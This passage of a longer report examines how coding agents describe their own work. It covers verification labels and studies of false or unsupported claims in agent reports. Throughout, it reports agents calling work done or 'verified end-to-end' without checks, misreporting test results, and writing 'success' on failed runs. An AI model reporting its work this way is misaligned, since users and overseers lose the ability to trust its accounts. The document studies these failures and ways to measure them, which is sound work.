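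Codex can't run some checks in the environment where it works. In the cloud, it runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says internet access is off by default while the agent works, so Codex might be unable to reach a company's storage service or download a missing tool. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for acknowledging such limits. On artificial tasks with obstacles such as missing files, the share in which it correctly reported that it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%. Those percentages are for whole tasks, so they don't measure how reliably Codex reports a single blocked check.

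An unofficial copy of a later prompt, *Codex system prompt* (2025), shows how Codex may mark individual checks. The agent puts a pass, fail or warning symbol before each command, and uses the warning only when a command failed because of the environment. In the example answer, the project's tests pass and a type checker gets a warning because some of its dependencies are missing. The instructions OpenAI published in May 2025 don't include these symbols, so the copy is weak evidence of how Codex worked in practice.

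The warning symbol is still a good idea. In the three-label scheme, a claim is "unverified" whether its check was blocked or the agent never tried it. The reader can act on a blocked check straight away, by installing the missing dependency or running the command on their own machine, for example, so the "still open" field should include the reason a claim is unverified.

The three symbols also have gaps. The prompt describes a failure as "agent error", so no symbol accurately describes a test that was failing before the agent started. The agent also decides whether to blame the environment or itself. The symbols apply to commands, so the reader has to work out which statements in the summary a passing command supports.

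### The Copilot verification report

GitHub Copilot users can install a plugin called doublecheck, which extracts the claims from a piece of AI-written text, searches the web for sources, and then looks for signs of invention, such as a citation that it can't find anywhere. Awesome Copilot's *doublecheck* defines its five ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VERIFIED | It found and linked a supporting source |
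| PLAUSIBLE | The claim fits general knowledge, but it found no specific source |
| UNVERIFIED | It found no evidence for or against the claim |
| DISPUTED | A credible source contradicts the claim |
| FABRICATION RISK | The claim matches a known pattern of invention |

The plugin skips code, and its documentation advises against using it for code review, so it could not label the export, but it is a model for the layout of a report. The documentation explains that "VERIFIED" means only that a source exists, and the source may be wrong, so the label is weaker than "tested".

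"PLAUSIBLE" and "UNVERIFIED" both describe claims without a source, and the difference is whether the model finds the claim believable. This mixes confidence in a claim with the basis for it, as Gwern's essay tags do. The problem is worse in the plugin's short format, where the model can rate a claim "PLAUSIBLE" without searching if it is already confident in it, according to a copy of the instructions hosted by BrowserAct. Readers can't tell from the rating whether the model searched and found nothing or never searched.

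The full report template in *Verification Report* (Velton, 2026) handles this better. For each unverified claim, it notes what the model searched for and why it found nothing. It puts disputed claims and suspected inventions first, with a recommendation such as looking up a citation in a legal database. A section headed "What Was Not Checked" covers claims that the plugin couldn't evaluate, for example because the source was behind a paywall. An agent's report could use the same order, with open questions first and passing tests last.

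The schemes and formats compare as follows with the fields of a labelled claim:

| Scheme or format | Version | Conditions | Basis | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | No | No | Only whether evidence is needed | Yes, including inherited citations | Claims with no traceable source |
| Brömme | Yes, for events and policies | Partly, as assumptions | A mechanism, with no short label | Yes | Yes, as a limitation |
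| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No separate label | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | No separate field | Only through the command and its output | Symbols on commands, in the unofficial copy | Yes | Checks that the environment blocked |
| doublecheck | No | No | Mixed with confidence | Web links | Yes, in the full report |

### How finely to divide claims, and what it costs

Full records get long quickly. The median report that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had four claims, so filling in six fields per claim would take 24 entries. Research reports are much denser. In the reports that Han and colleagues used to check their system, human annotators found about seven claims per paragraph, which would take more than 40 entries.

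An agent can combine claims if a single check covers them all and the reader would respond to each in the same way. The 42 unit tests can be one claim, because one command ran them and the developer has no reason to treat any of them differently. "The export is fast and nothing else broke" needs to be two claims, because the developer would check each part differently.

Words such as "all" and "done" need particular care. In one session from Yang and colleagues, the task was to replace text boxes with a dropdown list on a web page. The agent changed one form, built the project successfully and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. A list of the controls it had changed would have made the omission easier to spot.

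Splitting a claim also lets an agent keep the parts that are true. Another agent reported that it had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code, so no tooltip appeared. If the report is treated as a single claim, the agent has to call it false or withdraw it, and the reader no longer learns that the other six tooltips were added.

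More categories make labelling less reliable, as the DEER results illustrate. Han and colleagues tested two models against annotators' labels for 728 claims from two reports, using F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The models scored between 59 and 69 when sorting claims into all six types, and about 80 when deciding only whether a claim was checkable. Two reports are a small sample, and some of the six types differ only in where a citation is. Still, the result supports using a short list of labels and recording finer distinctions in the other fields.

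Each extra field is also something the agent can get wrong. An agent that invents a test run can invent its commit number as well. Software could copy the version and the output from the work record, leaving the agent to write the statement, the conditions and any open questions. Brömme warns that capturing more evidence can create privacy and retention problems. If a log from the export job contains customers' details, for example, the report should link only to the timing line.

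Detailed reports take longer to read, but hiding the detail can keep readers from seeing what they need. The doublecheck plugin originally gave a short summary unless the user asked for the full report. According to Velton, most users didn't know they could ask, so they saw only a summary table even for legal analysis. Velton changed the plugin to automatically give the full report for legal and regulatory content, and for any text with a disputed claim or a suspected fabrication. Velton doesn't give figures for how many users missed the option.

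Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to put most effort into the claims that determine what they accept, merge or deploy. One report in their sample had a wrong count, but its comparison of directories was still usable. The false claim that a fix was on a merged pull request could have led a team to release software without the fix. In the export report, the running time and the removed column should have all six fields, and the unit tests need one line, such as "Tested: 42 unit tests pass on commit 4f2a", with a link to the output.

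## How often do ordinary agent reports claim more than was checked?

In the best sample so far, 162 of 435 reports by coding agents (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues found these claims by comparing the reports with the matching work records. The rate is a rough baseline for basis labels to improve on, and how reliable it is depends on where the reports came from and what counted as unsupported.

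### The sessions in SWE-chat

All 435 reports come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions. The sessions come from public GitHub projects whose developers installed Entire, a tool that logs each session and links the log to the resulting commit. The logs contain the user's messages and the agent's replies, commands and command outputs, so a researcher can check a report against the record of the work. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects.

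These developers aren't typical. They are early adopters of a new tool who agreed to publish their sessions, about 16% of which come from the tool's own code repository. The sessions include no private company code. Claude Code produced 85% of the sessions in the April 2026 release and 69% in September. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models accounted for 94.9% of annotated responses in the sessions published by April. The results are therefore weak evidence about other companies' models.

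The collection also misses some of the worst sessions. If a user throws away everything the agent produced, there is no commit, and the log never reaches the public repository. Baumann and colleagues give the average session a success score of 73.2 out of 100, and calculate that this would drop to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero. A false claim that the work is done is one reason to give up on an agent, so the missing sessions probably make the 37% figure too low for this group of developers. It is unknown whether private projects would raise or lower it.

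### What counted as an unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool outputs, and a second verified the judgments.

A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something specific that went beyond them. Lack of a test did not make a claim unfaithful, so the claim that `npm install` had generated a file was accepted, although its basis label would be "unverified". The 37% therefore leaves out many claims for which a label would still be useful to the reader.

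Most of the affected reports had more than one problem: 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues also ran an automatic detector on 409 of the reports, and its published error rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of these, so the 57 reports with three or more must average nearly six each. A randomly chosen report probably has no identified problem, but a report that has one often has several.

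With 435 reports, chance could move the 37% by about 4.5 points either way. The choice of threshold matters far more. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from a team at the research lab Transluce, used a model to judge SWE-chat sessions for "overselling" and found severe cases in only 1.8% of them. To count as severe, the agent had to do something flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or the false claim had to cover something serious, such as untested code going live. The rubric excludes honest mistakes from the severe category. Both figures can be right if most unfaithful claims are ordinary errors with limited consequences.

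Controlled tests can produce much higher rates. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), counting only runs in which the agent had not read every required file, 59–96% ended in a misleading report, depending on the model.

### Real checks and wider claims

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of disputes in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the work record and set aside 56 that they couldn't settle from it. They sorted the remaining 339 into four categories with eleven subtypes.

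| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating task success | 235 (69.3%) | Calling work complete when part is missing (110); promising behaviour under a condition the code doesn't handle (71); treating an intermediate result as proof that something functions (56) |
| Misreporting observations | 45 (13.3%) | Results of checks (21); what the agent did, or when (13); quantities (11) |
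| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect rules about how software behaves (17) |
| Misattributing evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version or state (12); wrong source (3) |

Some claims fall into more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 339. Two researchers coded the claims independently and agreed well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

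The OpenCode plugin, the Biome run and the health check each belong to a different category. The plugin's 19-millisecond test was good evidence that its own start-up code no longer hung, but the test used none of the services that the plugin uses in a real start. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", which left some room for doubt, but the report ended by assuring the user that start-up would not hang. Yang and colleagues class this as an intermediate result treated as proof.

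In the Biome case, the mistake came earlier, when the agent filtered the tool's output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". The agent could not see any error message without that word. The project's build and localisation checks did pass, but the agent misreported the result of the Biome check when it wrote "All clean".

In the health check case, the agent relied on the result of a promotion, the step that moves a new version into production. The commit listed in that result was an older one. The service was healthy, but it was running without the fix, so the evidence was for the wrong version.

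In all three cases the agent ran a check but claimed more than the check covered. Outright invention seems less common in these disputes. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed.

Scope explains only part of the problem. In the largest subtype, with 110 claims, the agent called work complete when part of it was missing. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a pull request that came from a contributor's fork, a personal copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository instead of the fork, so the pull request had not changed. The tests were sound, but more tests on the same code would not have revealed the mistake.

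All 339 claims come from disputes in which a user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. Users can easily notice a missing feature but may never revisit a wrong explanation of a bug, so the mix of errors across all reports could be different.

### What a wrong claim costs

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the challenge in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns, 12.71 minutes of recorded time and about 35 tool calls by the agent. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. One case in ten took more than half an hour.

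The recorded time covers the agent's responses and commands, but not the gap between an agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user may be reading, testing or wondering what happened. It therefore probably understates how much time the user loses.

However, some of this time would have been necessary anyway. In the pull request case, the user came back because the page still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again, saw no change, worked out that it had the wrong repository, and finally pushed to the fork. An accurate report would have spared the user from discovering the problem and perhaps shortened the search, but the agent would still have had to push to the fork.

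Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases. Yang and colleagues used a model to label the emotion in 849 messages from them and reviewed its labels. About 40% of the messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first challenge in each case, the figure was 31%. Some of the dissatisfaction must be about broken software rather than the report, and the comparison can't separate the two.

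### Inaccurate self-reporting in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a larger collection of 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents, mostly inside code editors. They counted episodes, which are breakdowns visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model read each session and extracted the episodes with quotations. A second pass removed episodes that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

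The model then labeled each episode with one or more of seven main symptoms. One of these is inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent misdescribes the current state of its work, for example by claiming a success that didn't happen or reporting an action it never took. Wrong predictions don't count as inaccurate self-reporting.

In one episode, a developer asked the agent to verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature was functionally complete. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including "executable verification", and that all 10 items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error, because the column for it did not exist.

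Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the breakdowns that developers complained about. It was more common among agents that run in a terminal (26.66%) than among those in code editors (20.36%). Only violations of an explicit constraint and misreadings of the developer's intent were more frequent overall. The 22.58% is a share of breakdowns, so it can't be compared with the 37%, which is a share of reports. Yang and colleagues found their disputed claims by starting from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations of inaccurate self-reporting, so the two studies aren't independent.

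The method probably misses many cases. A developer who quietly fixes the code leaves no objection in the log. The second pass also removed episodes in which the agent seemed not to have done something but the log might have omitted the action. These episodes made up 36% of the discarded records. The precaution was sensible, since many exports don't show every tool call, but some of those records may have described real false reports.

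Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. Users can see fewer false reports even when the share rises, for example if the number of episodes halves and the share goes from 20% to 25%. The rise in share was statistically significant across all sessions but not within terminal sessions or editor sessions separately. Terminal sessions have a higher share and became more common later in the period, so the change in mix may explain part of the rise.

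Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may favour working code and complete-sounding answers over honest reporting, which is harder to measure. They can't test this with their logs. The safer conclusion is that agents improved at other parts of the job at least as fast as at describing their work.

### Which errors would a label expose?

An agent that labelled its claims honestly would still have made some of these errors. The 339 disputed claims have 352 subtype assignments because a few claims have two. Sorting the subtypes by their definitions gives a rough idea of how much labels could help, though the sorting is a judgment and not an experimental result.

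In about 29% of the assignments (101), the right label would have been "unverified" or "assumed". They include intermediate results treated as proof, faulty technical explanations and claims about where information came from. The plugin's start-up in OpenCode was unverified. Another agent said a message was missing because the tool, Fractor, doesn't print it in a dry run (a trial run that changes nothing). The user then produced a dry run that had printed the message. With the label "assumed", the user would have known that the agent hadn't checked this rule.

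Roughly half (181) involve overstated completeness or unhandled conditions. A label helps with these only if the agent realises it hasn't checked something. One agent added a filter to hide certain saved sessions from a list, and its tests passed. But under one condition the code returned before gathering the sessions to hide, so the filter did nothing. An agent that hadn't thought of this condition would write "tested" in good faith. If it also listed the conditions its tests covered, a reviewer who knew the code might notice that this one was missing.

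The remaining 20% (70) are misreported observations and cases where the evidence came from the wrong object or version. A "tested" label alone would not correct these errors and might make them more convincing. The agent had run or read the checks behind both "All clean" and "deployed and healthy", so exposing those errors would require the evidence and version fields.

Agents already misuse such labels. Transluce's rubric includes a session in which an agent added a link to a website's sidebar. The agent tested two related functions properly, but its request for the page itself only reached a sign-in screen. It still listed the link under "Verified working". The rubric treats this as a borderline case because the agent had written the link and deployed the code, and the user could check it by glancing at the page. Under the definitions of the three labels, the agent should have marked the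 link as unverified, since nobody had seen it on the page.

The label "Tested: all my tests pass" can also be accurate when the work is wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on features that change in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed a hidden set of tests. In 239 stages, the agent's tests covered every listed criterion and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests, most often because the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong.

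## Do the labels match the checking that was done?

An auditor can hide the labels, read the work record, and decide for each claim whether the agent ran or observed a relevant check, then count how often the labels agree with those decisions. None of the studies below did this with the labels "tested", "assumed" and "unverified", but several made similar comparisons, such as checking "tests pass" against the commands in a log, or "success" against the contents of a database.

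### Precision and recall

Suppose an agent's reports contain 40 claims, and an auditor gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Label in the report | Record shows a relevant check | Record shows none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Assumed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Unverified | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| All claims | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The agent labelled 20 claims "tested", and the record supports that label for 14 of them, so the label's precision is 14/20, or 70%. The record also shows that the agent tested 18 claims in all. It labelled 14 of those "tested", so the label's recall is 14/18, or 78%.

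Without labels, the chance that the agent had tested any given claim would be 18/40, or 45%. With labels, the chance is 70% for a claim marked "tested" and 4/20, or 20%, for any other claim. The labels are far from perfect, but the developer can use them to decide which claims to check first.

A developer who trusts the six wrong "tested" labels skips six checks that nobody has done. The four tested claims with other labels can only waste time, because the developer might repeat checks that the agent had already run.

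Twenty "tested" labels are too few to estimate precision, the share of those labels that are correct. If an audit found 14 of 20 correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. An auditor would need more than 300 labels to estimate it within five percentage points, and more if wrong labels cluster in a few reports, as unfaithful claims did in Yang and colleagues' sample.

### Labels that score well but don't help

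An auditor who counted only false "tested" labels would give a perfect score to an agent that labelled everything "unverified", even though a label that never varies tells the developer nothing. Here is how four ways of labelling the same 40 claims would score:

| Labelling | False "tested" labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's labels above | 6 | 70% | 78% | 74 |
| Everything "tested" | 22 | 45% | 100% | 62 |
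| One safe claim "tested", the rest "unverified" | 0 | 100% | 6% | 11 |
| Everything "unverified" | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 0 |

An overcautious agent has low recall, and one that labels everything "tested" has low precision. F1, which combines the two, is less useful here because it gives 62 to a report that labels everything "tested", even though such a report is no more informative than one without labels. The gap between 70% and 20% is a better measure because it shows how much a "tested" label changes what the developer should expect.

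An agent can also raise its score by splitting easy claims. If it reported the 42 unit tests as 42 separate claims, it would have 55 correct "tested" labels out of 61, and precision would rise from 70% to 90% with no improvement in the labels that matter. The auditor should decide how to divide claims before scoring them, for example by counting one claim per check.

The label "assumed" is harder to score. The auditor can see in the log whether a check happened, but has to judge whether an unchecked claim is a premise of the work or a result of it. The 40 claims also include only what the agent wrote down. If the agent never mentioned that another service might read the removed column, its score would not change. Measuring recall for assumptions would take a separate list of them, perhaps from someone who knows the project.

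### Support and truth in financial answers

Perfect precision and recall would show that the labels match the record, but the claims could still be false. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) measured support and truth separately. The study gave 230 financial questions, taken from real requests, to 18 agent configurations. Each configuration pairs a model with a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools.

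A model split every answer into single factual claims. For each claim, an auditing agent first checked whether the record supported it. Tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations from retrieved figures counted as support, but the answering agent's own reasoning didn't. The auditor then judged whether the claim was true, searching for outside sources where the record was insufficient or contradictory.

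Three of the published cases show how the two judgments can combine:

| Claim | Does the record support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation averaged roughly 3% a year over 1915–1970 | Yes, in reading notes that the agent retrieved | No, the book behind the notes gives about 2.5% |
| The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and the return that equity investors want | No | Yes |
| Shares in Pop Mart, a Chinese company, had risen 16.6% since the start of the year | No, a report that the agent retrieved had them down 18% | No |

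The published figures for all 18 configurations add up to about 232,700 claims, of which the record supported about 75%. The auditor refuted 231 of the roughly 174,300 supported claims. It confirmed about 77% of the unsupported claims, refuted about 2%, and couldn't settle the rest.

The 231 is probably too low, because the auditor could reuse material from the record when it judged whether a claim was true. If the agent had read a wrong figure and nothing else in the record conflicted with it, the auditor might have accepted the figure too.

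Given these results, an auditor can't score labels by checking whether the claims are true. If an agent labelled every unsupported claim "tested", every label would be wrong, but about three-quarters of the claims would be true.

Unsupported claims are riskier from some agents than from others. With GPT-6 Astra running in Codex CLI, 14.8% of claims were true but unsupported, and 0.9% of answers contained a claim that was both unsupported and refuted. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Pi harness, 1.5% of claims were true but unsupported, and 41.7% of answers contained an unsupported claim that was refuted. Length explains part of the difference, since the DeepSeek answers averaged 127 claims and the Astra answers 32. But among the unsupported claims that the auditor could confirm or refute, it refuted 29.5% of DeepSeek's and 0.2% of Astra's. A reader could reasonably leave more of Astra's "assumed"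 claims unchecked than of DeepSeek's.

That leniency shouldn't extend to the export example. A model can learn what "cost of capital" means during training, but not whether a company's billing service reads a particular column. So the high share of true claims among the unsupported ones probably doesn't hold for assumptions about private projects.

The rate of true but unsupported claims also varies with the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 made such claims 12% of the time in a harness called Pi and 47% of the time in one called DSH. Zhou and colleagues compared three models across three harnesses and found that the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in this rate and the model for 8.8%. The harnesses differed in their instructions and tools, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Anyone who publishes a precision figure for an agent's labels should name the harness, because the figure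 may not hold in another one.

Support in this benchmark is also broader than testing, since it includes figures that an agent merely copied from a company report.

### "Tests pass" and "done"

Claims about a test run seem to be much more reliable than claims that a task is finished. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small code repositories, each with a three-step task, and withheld a set of tests. Some runs included a one-page file of coding rules, some a neutral file of the same length, and some no file.

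For Claude Code and Codex CLI, Dhuri could read the commands in the log. Both agents ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps, and 267 of those messages said that the tests passed. If "tests pass" counts as a "tested" label, these results are the closest to precision and recall in any of these studies. All 267 claims followed a test run, and the agents made the claim in 93% of the steps in which they ran tests.

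Both figures are rough. The log check confirmed that tests ran before the message, but not that they ran after the last code edit. In the other 21 steps, some tests may have failed, in which case the agent was right not to claim a pass. Across all four agents, though, Dhuri found no message that claimed passing tests while the repository's original tests were failing.

Completion claims did worse. Dhuri counted an overclaim when a message said the work was complete but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. This is a lenient standard, since a "complete" feature that failed a third of the hidden tests would not count as an overclaim. In the main set of tasks, 11 of 209 completion claims were overclaims, and a separate set of tasks had two more.

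All 11 came from Codex CLI in runs with the rules file. One rule required an idempotency key, a unique code that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for any operation a caller might retry. Codex CLI required keys for operations where the task hadn't asked for them. Its own tests passed, but most of the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. In one step, the agent reported that all 17 of its tests passed and that the work was done, but only one of three hidden tests passed.

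"Tested: 17 tests pass" would have been an accurate label for that step, but it would have been useful to add "Assumed: callers will send an idempotency key". The agent mentioned the key but presented it as a feature of the finished work. If the agent had labeled it as an assumption, a developer whose existing programs send no such key could have rejected it immediately.

The 5% overclaim rate shouldn't be taken as typical. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, where the later steps inherited the first step's mistake. Dhuri ran each combination once, wrote the hidden tests and was the only person to rate the messages. Dhuri also accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the rules file is defensible, so the hidden tests enforce one of two reasonable interpretations.

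### What a "success" signal is worth

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a larger number of completion claims. Part of the study uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do tasks in simulated apps, such as ones for shopping, payments and music. An agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program then checks what changed in the apps.

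Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote one of the two signals, it wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. This is a share of failures, and a reader who sees "success" doesn't yet know whether the run failed. The counts in the study also make it possible to work out how often the signal was right:

| Signal | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "success" | 589 | 1,425 | 2,014 |
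| "fail" | 0 | 454 | 454 |
| All signals | 589 | 1,879 | 2,468 |

The "success" signal has a precision of about 29% (589 of 2,014 runs) and a recall of 100%, because every successful run ended with it. Since 24% of all the runs succeeded, seeing "success" raises the chance that a run succeeded by only about five percentage points. The "fail" signal was always right, but it appeared in only 24% of the failed runs.

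These figures cover two of the four agent designs that Advani examined. Advani excluded the other two because they wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs that ended with a signal. A developer could learn nothing from those signals, just as they could learn nothing from a report that labelled every claim "tested".

The AppWorld models are all old, with GPT-4o among the newest. Advani also studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In about 36% of the failures the agent told the customer that the job was done, in 44% it either admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the request over, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

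A claim of success is far more likely to be true on tau2-bench than on AppWorld because most tau2-bench runs succeeded. If every successful run ended with such a claim, about 93% of the claims would be true on tau2-bench, compared with 29% on AppWorld. A label's precision therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks are, and an auditor who measures it on easy tasks will get a figure that is too high for harder ones.

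In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with just under half in the airline and retail tasks. The simulated telecom customer can check the result independently, which might discourage false claims. Advani offers this as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in one domain that also differs from the others in other respects.

A false report of success is only indirect evidence about whether labels match the checking done, because the agent may have checked its work and got a misleading result. In many AppWorld runs, however, the agent's log should have ruled out the claim. The false successes typically contained many calls that looked things up and none that changed anything. An agent asked to place an order has no basis for reporting success if its log shows only lookups.

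### What counts as a match

An audit's result can depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether a claim matches the evidence. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) checked ten announcements that a fix was in place, all from one account on a platform where many agents work together. They looked for the protective code each announcement described.

Four of the ten failed because the code wasn't in the file that the announcement named. Two still failed when the authors searched all the code they had chosen to examine. But by the authors' breakdown, the described code existed somewhere in all four failed cases. It was in a different file in two and in a different directory in a third. The authors call the fourth failure "not reproducible" because the code was within their search area and they hadn't recorded the rule that made it fail.

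Ten claims are also too few to establish a rate. The authors' interval for the 40% runs from about 12% to 74%. The ten are all the claims of this kind on the platform, so the count is complete for that system but gives no evidence about others. The authors run the platform, and one of them operates the account that made the announcements, so the results may not describe an agent working alone.

Another check in the audit required the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement. An agent that fixed a file, announced the fix and then left the file alone would fail this check, so the three failures it produced mean little. The audit does show that an announcement can name the wrong place for a real fix. A reader could catch that mistake by opening the file that the claim names, but not from a label such as "tested".

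In *Kosmos* (2025), a paper about a research agent of that name, scientists marked a sample of the agent's statements from data analysis, literature review and interpretation as supported, refuted or unsure. "Supported" meant that the expert found the statement accurate or could reproduce it, which is closer to "true" than to "backed by the work record". Separating the three kinds of statement would also help an audit of labels, because an expert can rerun an analysis and look up a paper, but can't check an interpretation in either way.

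The organisers reviewed every "unsure" answer. If a statement was badly formed or lacked information, they clarified it or supplied what was missing, then asked the expert to decide again. For those statements, the experts' final answers were about an improved version that readers of the original report never saw. An audit of labels should count a claim as too vague to settle when the report doesn't give enough detail, because the developer would lack that detail too.

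### Can a model do the comparison?

Reading logs claim by claim is slow, so a large audit would probably need a model to do most of it. Two of these studies reached very different results on how well that works. Zhou and colleagues had their auditing agent and financial experts judge whether the record supported each of 2,126 claims. The agent agreed with the experts' final verdict 92.3% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (93.1%).

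Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tau2-bench, no judge scored above 0.65. On AppWorld, where Advani compared false successes with failures that the agents had admitted, the best score was 0.54. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

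The judges tended to rate runs that ended with confident phrases such as "successfully processed" as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the outcome. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail ones, or the reverse.

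The two studies probably differ because the financial auditor had to cite specific evidence for each claim, while Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole run. The judges were also older models. Neither study tested whether the task caused the difference, but this explanation suggests that a model auditing labels should have to cite the log entry behind each "tested" label.

Even with 92% agreement, the auditor may get about one claim in thirteen wrong, so a difference of two or three points between two agents' precision could easily come from auditing errors.

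### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies asked agents to label their claims as tested, assumed or unverified and then checked the labels against the record, so there are no real figures to compare with the 70% and 78% in the invented case. Dhuri's 288 steps come closest, but they cover only the claim that tests pass. That is one of the easiest claims to get right, especially in small repositories where the task asked for tests.

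The studies also don't show how often an agent labels a claim "assumed" after checking it, or whether it accurately states what a check covered. They don't measure how many assumptions an agent leaves out of its report either. That may be the most serious gap, because a wrong assumption like the one about the removed column can break something outside the project.

The coding reports that Yang and colleagues examined don't show whether labels match the checking, because nobody had told those agents to state what each claim was based on. Having to choose a label might make an agent look back at its log and correct itself, or the agent might write "tested" as readily as it now writes "done".

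## Does asking or training an agent to report honestly work?

The easiest way to get a more honest report is to ask for one in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers who build on that model, includes a paragraph to add before long unsupervised runs. It tells the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before reporting progress, to report only work it can support with evidence, and to say explicitly when something is not yet verified. The model should also show the output if tests fail, mention any step it skipped, and state without hedging when something is done and verified.

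These rules come close to the labels. A claim backed by a tool result is "tested", and the model must disclose when a result is "unverified". The rule against hedging discourages reports that mark everything as unverified. But the rules have no equivalent of "assumed", so an agent could follow all of them and never mention that it removed a column without knowing who else read it.

Anthropic says the paragraph nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to elicit them. The company gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks, so the rate could have fallen from 30% to 1% or from 3% to 0.1%. Outright fabrication may also be a small part of the problem, since it was rare in the disputes that Yang and colleagues analysed.

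### Which mistakes the instruction could catch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, covers false reports in everyday use. The company sampled 886 uses of a nearly final version by its own staff and had Claude pick out clear mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 16 uses (1.8%), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41 (4.6%), it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in three it invented key details. The sample didn't test the audit instruction. It also counts only clear mistakes, so its rates can't be compared with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found.

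In one case, Claude edited a workflow that builds a revenue report. It ran several checks on the code but never ran the workflow, then told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". The user ran it immediately and it failed. In another case, Claude wrote that one customer's requests might end up using another customer's credentials. When the user questioned this, Claude found that the test session it had created to investigate contained no activity. An agent that checked its claims against tool results should catch both mistakes, because no tool result supported either claim.

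The instruction is less likely to help when a tool result supports only part of a claim. In one case, Claude was monitoring a new release and reported that it looked healthy, with no errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An agent that looked only for supporting evidence would have kept the claim. In its audit, the agent would also have to check what the search covered, which would have led to a narrower claim such as "no errors of this type so far".

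### Guidance for later models

The sample instructions in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* come closer to covering "assumed". They tell the model to state its assumption when it proceeds without an answer to a question, and to say in its summary which reading of an ambiguous task it implemented. If something blocks part of the work, the model should finish the rest and say exactly what it left out and why.

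The guide also suggests asking for a final summary that makes sense on its own. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long tasks than Fable 5, and its final message sometimes covers only the last step. Such a message could be accurate and still leave out most of the task.

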